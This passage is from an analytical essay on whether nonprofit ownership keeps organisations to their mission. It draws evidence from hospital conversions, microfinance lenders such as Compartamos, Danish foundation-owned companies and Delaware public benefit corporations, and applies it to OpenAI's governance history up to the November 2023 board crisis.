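The difference between nonprofits and for-profits in the third row is small enough to be due to chance. Both kinds of private hospital took Medicaid patients from public hospitals and left the public hospitals with uninsured patients, for whom hospitals received no bonus. The public hospitals' share of California's uninsured patients rose from 38 to 48 percent in five years.

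Public hospitals had little reason to compete for the money because they couldn't keep it. For every $100 a hospital received, the local government that owned it cut its own contribution by about $100. Public ownership kept these hospitals from chasing profitable patients, but it also let local governments take money meant for the poor and use it elsewhere.

The private hospitals mostly put their subsidies into financial assets instead of care or equipment. Infant deaths, which should respond quickly to better care, fell no faster in areas where more Medicaid births had moved to private hospitals. Duggan concludes that nonprofit managers are no more altruistic than for-profit ones, but his data don't quite establish this. The estimated $15 difference in the last row has a standard error of $53, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −$89 to $119. The evidence is stronger that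 nonprofits' spending didn't rise with the subsidy. But this doesn't rule out altruism, since a manager might have been saving to build a clinic for the poor ten years later.

### Nonprofits with for-profit neighbours

The closest statistical parallel to a nonprofit AI laboratory surrounded by companies is a nonprofit hospital with many for-profit rivals. Horwitz and Nichols studied such hospitals in *Hospital ownership and medical services* (2009), using annual surveys of American city hospitals from 1988 to 2005. They sorted 45 medical services by profitability and compared markets where for-profits had more than 15 percent of admissions with markets where for-profits had less than 10 percent, counting nearby hospitals more heavily.

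| Service | Profitability | Difference in the share of nonprofits offering it where for-profits are common |
|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery | High | +4.8 percentage points |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | High | +5.8 points |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | −5.9 points |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | −6.0 points |

These figures come from Horwitz and Nichols's working paper, which adjusts for hospital size, teaching status and detailed characteristics of the local population. Home nursing provides a further check because its profitability changed. It was profitable from about 1993 to 1997, and during that period nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit rivals were more likely than other nonprofits to offer it. The difference disappeared after Congress cut payments for home nursing.

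Nonprofits offered less psychiatric emergency care where for-profits neglected it, instead of filling the gap. Horwitz and Nichols think the most likely explanation is that nonprofits want to treat as many people as they can and use profitable services to pay for unprofitable ones. Suppose a hospital earns $10 million from heart surgery and loses $10 million on psychiatric emergencies. If a new rival takes half the heart patients, the hospital has to make up $5 million, even if its board cares no more about profit than before.

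In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000), Duggan argues that competition with for-profits probably explains why nonprofits differed in their response to California's subsidy, and that tight finances do not. Differences in nonprofits' governing boards between markets were also consistent with a stronger interest in profit where for-profits were common. Competition may therefore affect a nonprofit's goals as well as its finances. Both this explanation and Horwitz and Nichols's predict mission drift, but a gift of money would help much more if theirs is right.

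For-profits may choose places where heart surgery pays and psychiatric care doesn't, and nonprofits there might offer the same services even without for-profit competitors. Horwitz and Nichols doubt that this explains their results, partly because for-profit and public hospitals showed no clear difference between the two kinds of market, and the results hardly changed when markets were classified by the first year of data. But when they looked only at changes within each city over time, which removes fixed differences between cities, almost none of the results were statistically significant. This was a weak test because for-profits' market share changes slowly, and Horwitz and Nichols don't claim to have proved cause and effect. Their *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011) found the same pattern in rural areas. Healthcare Dive reports that a later update of their work again found that nonprofits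 behaved more like for-profits where for-profits were common.

### Hospitals that changed owners

A hospital that changes from nonprofit to for-profit ownership keeps its building, its town and many of its patients, so studying conversions removes some of the selection problem. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) followed 237 hospitals that converted and 631 similar ones that stayed nonprofit. According to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014), the converting hospitals' finances improved, but their death rates, measures of good practice and share of poor or minority patients did not differ from the other hospitals'. Jha told the Harvard Gazette that profit status was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

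That is reassuring about OpenAI's conversion only if the comparison is fair. The converting hospitals were struggling, and the researchers matched them to others by size, location and teaching status, according to Times-Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016). A struggling hospital might have got worse without a buyer's money, so "no change" could mean that the money helped and the new owner did harm. Conversions in the 1990s were generally associated with higher death rates, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*, so the period may matter too.

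Herpfer and colleagues used a longer record and a different method to try to separate the effects of conversion from those of a hospital's existing troubles. Their data cover 5,064 hospitals that began as private nonprofits or public hospitals, of which 509 became for-profit between 1991 and 2019. Some states make conversion difficult, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval, and these laws changed at different times. A hospital's own troubles don't change state law, so Herpfer and colleagues could use the laws as an instrumental variable, isolating conversions that happened because the state made them easier.

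Research on hospitals found that converting from nonprofit to for-profit ownership led them to spend less on emergency rooms, treat fewer Medicaid patients and employ fewer social workers, while performing more profitable surgery. Patient satisfaction fell. Conversion also burdened nearby hospitals that had stayed nonprofit, whose emergency rooms became busier. People with business degrees replaced doctors on the converted hospitals' boards.

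The method works only if the laws affect hospitals solely through conversion. Herpfer and colleagues report several checks, one of which found that the laws had no effect on conversions in the opposite direction. But the paper is an unfinished draft that still contains the researchers' notes to each other, and its results apply mainly to hospitals where the law determined whether they converted.

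The researchers' explanation is that nonprofit hospitals had needed to provide these services to keep their federal tax exemption, and cut them after conversion. If the exemption was the reason they provided the services, a nonprofit without such conditions might behave much like a company, which weakens the case for relying on nonprofit status alone.

The evidence on public hospitals is more worrying. In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied 258 public hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. The new operators increased profits by cutting jobs, raising prices and choosing better-paying patients and services. Nearby hospitals didn't take in all the poor patients whom the privatized hospitals no longer treated, so fewer poor people got hospital care. An earlier version of the paper found this drop only in markets with few competing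 hospitals. Deaths rose among patients aged 65 and over, and among people aged 55 to 64, especially in poor areas. Duggan and colleagues estimate that by the end of the period, privatization led to about 920 additional deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 per additional death.

A private operator can be a nonprofit, so privatisation isn't the same as conversion to for-profit ownership. Governments also choose which hospitals to privatise, and may choose those already in decline. Still, the findings fit Hart and colleagues' prediction about cost cutting by private contractors.

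### Why the results disagree

Joynt and colleagues found that poor patients' share of admissions didn't change after hospitals became for-profit, while Herpfer and colleagues found that converted hospitals had fewer Medicaid patients. Joynt and colleagues also found that margins improved, but Herpfer and colleagues found no overall gain after accounting for higher taxes and lost public support. The studies' different years and methods may explain the disagreement. Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals in California pursued profitable patients as much as for-profits did. Rural nonprofits, however, responded less than for-profits when a service's profitability changed.

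What hospital managers can control explains some of the disagreement. Horwitz and Nichols note that hospitals cannot easily, and sometimes cannot legally, turn away patients who pay poorly, but that managers have some freedom to open or close a whole service. Doctors decide most of what happens to a patient with a heart attack. Studies of death rates and standard treatments may therefore find little difference between owners, while studies of which services a hospital offers find considerable differences. An AI laboratory's nearest equivalent to a list of services is how it divides computing power and staff between products and safety research, so that division is the first place to look for mission drift.

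Public hospitals also seem to differ more from private hospitals than nonprofit and for-profit hospitals differ from each other. In California in 1990, the share of patients on Medicaid was nearly three times as large at public hospitals as at nonprofits, which barely differed from for-profits. But public hospitals often exist to serve the poor, so the difference between them and nonprofits partly reflects their purpose as well as their ownership.

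### From hospitals to AI laboratories

Hospitals change more slowly than AI laboratories. A hospital that puts off buying a scanner can usually buy it the next year and keep most of its patients. Nonprofits made up 64 percent of American city hospitals in 1988 and 65 percent in 2005, so for-profit competition changed what they offered without driving them out. An AI laboratory that falls a year behind may not get the chance to catch up, so competition probably puts more pressure on nonprofit laboratories than on nonprofit hospitals.

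Researchers, insurers and inspectors can count deaths, pressure ulcers and emergency visits, but nobody has a comparable count of the dangers that a careful AI laboratory avoided. By Hansmann's reasoning, ownership should therefore matter more in AI, but without such a count, a nonprofit laboratory could also drift for years before an outsider noticed.

Regulation could make the difference between nonprofit and for-profit owners either smaller or larger in hospitals than in AI laboratories. Rules on staffing, emergencies and inspections limit how badly a for-profit hospital can behave, so the difference might be larger in an industry with fewer rules. But if Herpfer and colleagues are right about the tax exemption, nonprofit hospitals behave well partly because the government pays them to. No tax rule requires an AI laboratory to test its models for dangerous abilities, so nonprofit ownership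 might make less difference there.

Hospitals don't race for a single prize. A for-profit rival can take a nonprofit's heart patients, but it can't make every other hospital obsolete. A mistake in one operating theatre doesn't endanger everybody else, as a mistake by the winner of Armstrong and colleagues' race would. A shift of five or six percentage points in the services that hospitals offer is an average over thousands of decisions, and a later board could reverse most of them. An AI laboratory may make only a few decisions of comparable importance, and some could be irreversible.

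The hospitals in these studies were also simpler organisations than OpenAI. None of the studies isolates the effect of a nonprofit board that controls a for-profit company whose employees own shares.

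## What studies of organisations that mix mission and profit found

Some organisations outside health care are structured more like OpenAI than any hospital is. Charities that lend to the poor have set up companies and kept some of the shares, while managers and investors own the rest. Foundations control Novo Nordisk and other large Danish companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's operating company.

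### Loan size as a measure of drift

Microfinance institutions make very small loans to poor people, and their purpose is easier to measure than an AI laboratory's. A lender that moves from poor to better-off customers starts making larger loans, so Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, treated a rise in the average loan as drift. They also looked for a weaker focus on women, a shift from villages to towns, and a shift to individual loans from group loans, in which borrowers vouch for each other instead of putting up collateral. Their data came from rating agencies and covered 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008.

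Mersland and Strøm found no drift in the microfinance industry as a whole. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income in developing countries roughly doubled over the period, and older lenders didn't make bigger loans than younger ones. Group and rural lending grew, and only the focus on women weakened.

Their explanation starts from a bank's accounts. Leaving aside deposits and risk, the average loan has to equal the sum of the cost and profit per client, divided by the lender's margin (the interest it charges minus the interest it pays). Here is the result for a hypothetical lender with a margin of 20 cents per dollar lent.

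| Cost per client | Profit per client | Average loan needed |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $10 | $250 |
| $40 | $20 | $300 |
| $30 | $20 | $250 |
| $30 | $10 | $200 |

In Mersland and Strøm's regressions on microfinance lenders, the average loan, where a larger size suggests richer clients, rose with both cost and profit, and the effect of cost was about one and a half times as large. A lender can therefore double its profit per client without leaving the poor if it cuts its costs by the same amount. If cost does drive drift, an AI laboratory's computing bill could push it towards richer customers even if nobody there was seeking personal wealth.

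Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a bigger loan also takes more work and earns more profit. Mersland and Strøm tried to isolate one direction by using each lender's earlier figures and national economic data, but they call the national data weak for this purpose. Average loan size can also mislead, because it can rise even when a lender keeps all its poor clients. If a lender with 1,000 clients who borrow $100 each adds 500 who borrow $400 each, its average loan doubles to $200.

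### Microlenders that converted

Mersland and Strøm used data that mixed lenders of all kinds, and they suggested later research on charities that had become for-profit companies. Mersland then joined D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues in such a study, *From NGOs to banks*, which followed 66 lenders that changed from charities to shareholder-owned firms. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the lenders converted between 1993 and 2011, and the researchers compared each new bank's results with an estimate of how it would have done as a charity.

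Conversion lowered interest rates by 3.9 percentage points, which would save someone who borrows $200 for a year about $8. Running costs also fell. But the average loan size rose sharply, so some of the borrowers who got the lower rates were probably richer than the lenders' original clients. Whether this was mission drift depends on the lender's purpose. Conversion helped lenders provide cheap credit but may have made them worse at reaching the very poorest.

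Women's World Banking, a network that promotes finance for women, compared converted and unconverted lenders in a group of about 25. The converted lenders grew faster and offered more products, but women became a smaller share of their clients. With so few lenders, one or two unusual cases could strongly affect the result. In contrast, Mersland and Strøm cite a 2004 study by Fernando, which found that 39 converted lenders had become financially stronger while keeping to their mission.

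### The sale of Compartamos

Compartamos, a Mexican lender to poor women, began as a charity in 1990. During the inflation of 1995 it raised its effective interest rate above 100 percent a year. Its managers kept rates high after inflation fell because they wanted to reach a million women as fast as possible and few competitors could undercut them. CGAP (2007), a development group that had given Compartamos a $2 million grant, considered this defensible while Compartamos was a charity, since any profit would still go to helping the poor.

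As a charity, Compartamos couldn't borrow much from commercial banks. In 2000 it and other investors moved the lending into a for-profit company. Annual growth in the number of borrowers then rose from 24 percent to 46 percent. The company kept charging high interest rates, but private shareholders now had a claim on the profits. CGAP dates the conflict between borrowers and investors from this point, seven years before the share sale that made it famous.

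In April 2007 the owners sold about 30 percent of the company for roughly $450 million. They had paid about $6 million for all their shares, a return of around 100 percent a year over eight years.

| Owner | Share before the sale | Approximate proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The Compartamos charity | 39.2% | over $100 million |
| ACCION, an American microfinance nonprofit | 18.1% | $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group | 10.6% | $40 million |
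| Directors, managers and other private investors | 32.2% | over $150 million |

Owners with a development purpose held 68 percent of the shares. They could have pressed for lower rates, but high rates also made their own shares more valuable. The charity planned to spend its $100 million mainly on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans, but part of that money came from overcharging poor people. As with the OpenAI Foundation, a ban on paying out profit can't prevent this, because it can happen without anyone at the charity taking money for themselves.

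In 2005 Compartamos took in about $88 for every $100 it lent. It spent $36 of this on running costs, $14 on the cost of funds, $3 on bad loans and $11 on taxes, and kept $24 as profit. CGAP calculated that if Compartamos had earned only what a typical Mexican bank earned on its shareholders' money, its interest yield would have fallen from 86 to 68 percent. Borrowers' rates would still have been high, because tiny loans cost a lot to administer.

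In *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance* (2007), the financial journalist Felix Salmon interprets CGAP as saying that the profits came at the expense of the poor, but CGAP's position was more divided. Compartamos's shares also fetched a high price because fund managers had few other Mexican shares to buy and because the company held a banking licence that it hadn't yet used. The part of the price due to these two factors did not come from borrowers.

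Compartamos defended its profits by saying that they funded its growth. The Star Tribune reported that it later had more than 900,000 clients, that seven new regulated lenders had started to compete with it, and that its rates had fallen from 115 percent. The argument is serious, since a woman who can't get a loan doesn't benefit from a low rate. But it justifies the profits that Compartamos reinvested, which were over 80 percent of the total, better than it justifies the sale, in which the owners sold existing shares and the bank received nothing. CGAP also doubted that growth had required such high profits, because development lenders and social investors had more money to place than good microlenders could absorb.

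Jonathan Lewis, who ran a rival source of microfinance capital, was more sceptical about competition. In *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* (2007), he pointed out that interest rates on microloans had stayed high in some countries with many lenders, and asked why current borrowers should overpay to attract investors for future borrowers.

Compartamos hadn't obviously drifted by Mersland and Strøm's main measure, average loan size. Its average loan was 5.4 percent of Mexico's national income per head, compared with a median of 43.5 percent among microlenders worldwide. It was still lending to people of modest means, and the dispute was about what it charged them.

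### Companies that foundations control

An industrial foundation is a foundation that owns a controlling stake in a business. Such foundations control Bosch in Germany and Tata in India, but they are most common in Denmark, which has enough of them for statistical studies. The working-paper version of *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) reports that companies with such owners plan further ahead. The foundations kept their stakes for longer than other owners, and their companies changed managers less often, borrowed less, invested for the longer term and were more likely to survive.

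Steen Thomsen, who led the research, said in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. He presumably meant the companies they own. He attributed the difference to owners who care more about whether a company is thriving than about short-term profit.

Selection could explain part of the difference in survival. Founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already large and profitable, and such companies tend to last anyway. Low borrowing may be a cause of foundation ownership as well as a result, because a foundation struggles to keep a company that needs a lot of outside capital. Nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped to fund the research, as Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum*. That doesn't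 make the findings wrong, but it is a reason for researchers without such funding to replicate them.

A company can also survive and be patient without keeping a promise to the public. A cigarette maker, for example, could borrow little, keep its managers for decades and outlive all its rivals. The Danish results are good evidence that a foundation can hold on to a company, but much weaker evidence of what the foundation will do with it.

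### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation openly used its control of Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, in the autumn of 2025. The company had recently replaced its chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's chair, Helge Lund, announced on 21 October that he would step down after a dispute over the pace of change. According to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*, the board had proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted much more extensive change.

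Lund, the vice chair and five other independent directors left. Four directors elected by employees stayed, along with Kasim Kutay, whom Novo Nordisk (2025) classed as not independent. Shareholders elected the replacements on 14 November. The result was never in doubt because the foundation controls 77 percent of the votes, as Asianet Newsable noted. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, was a former chief executive of the company and already chaired the foundation. He said he would stay for three years at most.

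The Novo Nordisk case shows that a foundation can remove most of a large company's board within weeks, which is a reason to take such powers seriously. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar power, on paper, to replace OpenAI's directors.

The foundation used this power to speed up a commercial recovery. BioSpace reported that the foundation wanted more aggressive changes and that the new board would support the new chief executive's massive restructuring plan. An investment fund with 77 percent of the votes might well have done the same. The foundation may have been right, since a failing drugmaker can't develop medicines or pay for grants. But it wasn't giving up profit for the sake of patients or science, so the episode doesn't show whether it would. Other investors also had less reason to resist this plan than one to withdraw a profitable drug.

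The new arrangement also weakens one check, because Sørensen chairs both bodies. If the foundation thought the company's board was failing, it would have to act against its own chair.

### The Delaware public benefit corporation

A PBC relies on a legal duty and has no controlling foundation unless its founders add one. *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020), written by two Delaware lawyers, dates the form to August 2013. The Delaware Code requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter.

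The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give that benefit against stockholders' returns and the interests of the people affected. Directors meet their duties in balancing these if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Suppose a laboratory's board must decide whether to delay a model for six months of safety tests, at a cost of $3 billion in lost sales. If its members have studied the evidence, a court would probably uphold either choice. The legal form therefore protects a cautious board from angry investors, but it doesn't require any board to be cautious.

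A director's shares don't by themselves create a conflict of interest unless they would in an ordinary company, so a founder who sits on the board with $20 billion in stock can usually still vote on how to balance profit and safety. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the interests, the law doesn't treat the failure as disloyalty or bad faith when determining their personal liability, unless the charter provides otherwise. Because Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, a director can neglect the public benefit at little personal risk.

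At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement about how well it has promoted the benefit. The statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of the company's success. The public has no right to see the statement. Founders can choose to require a yearly statement, publication or an outside certifier in the charter.

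Only stockholders above the minimum stake described earlier can sue over how the board balances profit and mission, though they can pool their holdings to reach it. An investor with 2 percent loses two cents of every dollar the company gives up for its mission, so she has more reason to sue a board for giving up too much profit than for giving up too little. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is always enough, so a campaign group could buy that much and sue the board for neglecting the mission. It would still have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational, and the statute gives it no special right to inspect the safety evidence it would need.

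It has become easier for a Delaware company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Section 363 of the PBC law once required a two-thirds vote for some changes, according to a guide from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021). The current section only restricts mergers with nonprofits, and nothing else in the PBC law sets a special vote for leaving. Delaware's ordinary rule therefore applies, so the board proposes a change to the charter and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. Unless the charter sets a higher threshold, a controlling stockholder and a friendly board can drop the public benefit whenever they agree to.

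### xAI leaves the form

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the rules are stricter in one respect. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year and to publish a report.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024, after about a year, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a report by the broadcaster CNBC. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time. The company filed the change with Nevada's secretary of state, but it attracted so little notice that Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the public benefit corporations in May 2025.

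A company can drop a legal form without drifting from its mission, and xAI could have gone on serving the same purpose as an ordinary company. But dropping the form removed the requirement for an outside assessment, which would have helped outsiders tell whether it did. The press also took a year to notice the change, which suggests that few people pay attention to these forms. A laboratory that wanted to make its status a stronger commitment could promise in its charter to give public notice months before any vote to give it up.

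### Money, votes and measurement

Concentrated control alone doesn't determine whether an organisation keeps its purpose. Owners with a development purpose held two thirds of Compartamos and accepted interest rates far above what its costs required. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has more than three quarters of the votes in Novo Nordisk and used them to demand faster change. A controlling owner can ignore other investors, but this helps the mission only if the owner will accept less money when mission and profit conflict.

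The source of funds affects how often that conflict comes up. Danish foundation-owned companies borrow little, so their lenders have few chances to press for a change of course. Compartamos wanted to grow faster than grants allowed, so it raised money from its borrowers and then from investors. Frontier AI laboratories are much closer to Compartamos in how they are funded. A laboratory funded only by its own profits, as a cautious Danish company might be, probably could not have bought the computing power to stay at the frontier.

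A measurable purpose helps outsiders notice drift early. Donors can see within a year or two that a microlender's loans are getting bigger, and can ask why or stop giving. PBC law lets the board choose the measure, and it is likely to prefer one that the company does well on. Even an honest measure can fail to show that owners are gaining while the people the organisation serves lose out. Donors who checked only loan size would have been satisfied with Compartamos, because the problem was in its interest rate and profit. A count of the safety tests an AI laboratory has run would have the same weakness. It would be more useful to know how often a bad test result delayed a release, and how much revenue the laboratory lost by waiting.

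## OpenAI under a nonprofit board, 2015 to 2023

Until 2023, OpenAI was the clearest case of a nonprofit board in charge of a frontier laboratory. The directors owed no duty to investors and could dismiss anyone, including the chief executive. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. Much of what the public knows about these years came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The trial exhibits need careful reading because lawyers chose them to win a case.

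### A charity with too few donors

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the founding certificate. Under the certificate, the charity's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would "seek to open source" it "when applicable". The certificate also contained the usual ban on payouts and required the charity's assets to go to another charity or to the government if it closed.

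In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or develop commercial products, according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also intended to make its research freely available.

In private, the founders were less attached to openness. In January 2016, months before the application, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). OpenAI had no investors yet, so investors can't be the whole reason for its later secrecy.

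Donations to OpenAI were modest. Musk agreed in early 2016 to give $20 million a year for three years. He gave $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017, but withheld his usual quarterly payment of $5 million in August 2017. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that when he was asked at the trial whether he had given anywhere near $1 billion, he put his total at $38 million. OpenAI's tax returns show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, mostly from gifts, though some early gifts passed through another charity.

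OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) argues that donations could never have paid for the computing power OpenAI needed. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. OpenAI was defending its restructuring when it wrote this, but Musk, its chief opponent, had privately agreed in December 2018. He told Altman that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year.

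### The quarrel over control

By 2017 the founders were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They could not agree on who would control it. One proposal that September gave Musk 51.2 percent of the equity and Altman, Sutskever and co-founder Greg Brockman 11 percent each. Sutskever suggested three board seats for Musk and one for each of the others, so that together they could block him. Musk wanted four seats and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

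Brockman and Sutskever objected that Musk could end up with absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might become a dictator by building AGI first. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared this fear, and so thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator himself. Musk broke off the talks and told them to either leave or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018.

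In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, founders leave the nonprofit form when they expect a large enough surplus. OpenAI's founders wanted to leave it because they expected enormous costs, and they stayed partly because they didn't trust each other with a for-profit company. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned in early 2018 that investors in a for-profit OpenAI might push it in the wrong directions. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it "as its cash cow".

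### The promise to step aside

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a laboratory that kept this promise would have no enmity towards a careful rival, and so no reason to cut safety to beat it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Laboratories that distrust each other will rarely judge a competitor careful enough, and the founders' emails about DeepMind show that they strongly distrusted it.

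There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause, though the company still presented it as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. The principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 drop the promise, according to Euronews (2026). The Charter remains public, and the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the new company to publish it.

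### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its roughly 100 employees into a for-profit partnership. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces how the nonprofit controlled this partnership and the company that Microsoft later invested in.

| Entity | Role |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | The nonprofit, whose board had the final say over everything below |
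| OpenAI GP LLC | Owned by the nonprofit; managed both for-profit entities on its behalf |
| OpenAI LP | The partnership in which early investors and staff held capped stakes |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | A for-profit company with OpenAI LP as majority owner and Microsoft as minority owner |

Investors signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns. A 2018 draft of the terms stated that OpenAI might never make a profit, that the directors owed duties only to the nonprofit, and that an investment was best viewed "in the spirit of a donation". Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, read the same draft and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He thought it would be hard to deny that its investors would care a great deal about returns.

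Returns to first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million would keep all of a $900 million return, but if the return were $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get $500 million of it.

After the first round, OpenAI negotiated each cap with the investor and expected the multiples to fall, which they did. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the evidence, cites Altman's remark in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". Microsoft was not part of the first round. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gave the company's target return as $92 billion on $13 billion invested, about seven times its money.

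However, the $92 billion cap would rise from 2025 with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year until OpenAI had paid it. Four increases of 20 percent would bring it to $191 billion even without inflation. A cap that more than doubles in four years restrains an investor much less than a fixed one, though Musk overstated the change when he claimed that the 2023 deal removed the caps.

The increases would have come at the nonprofit's expense. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, explained that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion to settle every capped claim. Everything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's own capped claim was only $6.08 billion of the $275 billion, or 100 times the $60.8 million at which OpenAI had valued the intellectual property the nonprofit contributed. OpenAI says the nonprofit's stake reflected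 an independent valuation. The table shows how much the increases could matter if they applied to every outside investor, leaving out inflation.

| Total paid out by OpenAI | Nonprofit's share at the original targets | Nonprofit's share after four increases |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | At most $6 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | At most $6 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $442 billion |

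The nonprofit's board had full legal control when OpenAI agreed to these terms, which didn't require changing the mission or taking away any director's vote. The directors may have thought a smaller share of a better-funded laboratory was worth having, and they were right if OpenAI couldn't have raised the money on stricter terms. Still, control rights did little to protect the nonprofit's residual claim once the laboratory needed billions of dollars from one supplier.

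### Microsoft's growing role

In July 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that this didn't conflict with the mission, because OpenAI could license its technology but didn't have to. In 2020 Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Altman defended the licence to Musk as the least compromising way to raise the billions needed to compete with DeepMind, and pointed out that OpenAI could still offer the model to its own customers.

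Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. According to Musk's lawyer, the new agreement gave it exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property and extended its access to AGI, which the earlier terms had excluded. Microsoft could also place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI, and Satya Nadella, its chief executive, acknowledged that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would then be a Microsoft employee. Nadella had written in April 2022 that he feared Microsoft would become "the next IBM", according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. The two companies therefore needed each other, but Microsoft was gaining more of what it would need to replace OpenAI.

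OpenAI's earlier statements are specific enough to compare with its conduct.

| What OpenAI said | What had happened by late 2023 |
|---|---|
| 2016: no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations | It had been Microsoft's partner since 2019 |
| 2016: no role planned in developing commercial products | It sold ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its models |
| 2018: it would publish less research as safety concerns grew | It published less |
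| March 2019: it would focus "exclusively" on new technology, not products | It agreed four months later that Microsoft would help to sell the technology |
| March 2019: caps on later investments should be lower | They were lower as multiples, but Microsoft's was due to grow from 2025 |

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) still described the nonprofit's mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the mission had stayed the same and that products, many of them free, were the best way to accomplish it. She may be right about the products, but an organisation that depended on a partner with a $92 billion target was constrained by a need for financial return. On this point at least, OpenAI had drifted from its mission without changing the wording.

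### Five days in November

The board had eight members in 2019 and six by November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

The directors had ample legal power to dismiss Altman. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, they were the nonprofit's only members, and a majority could remove another director with or without cause by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice. Dismissing the chief executive required either a board meeting with 48 hours' notice or the written consent of every director. Four of the six directors could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman from the board and then dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. The procedure in 2023 may have differed, since the 2017 bylaws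 allowed at most seven directors and OpenAI must have amended them to have eight.

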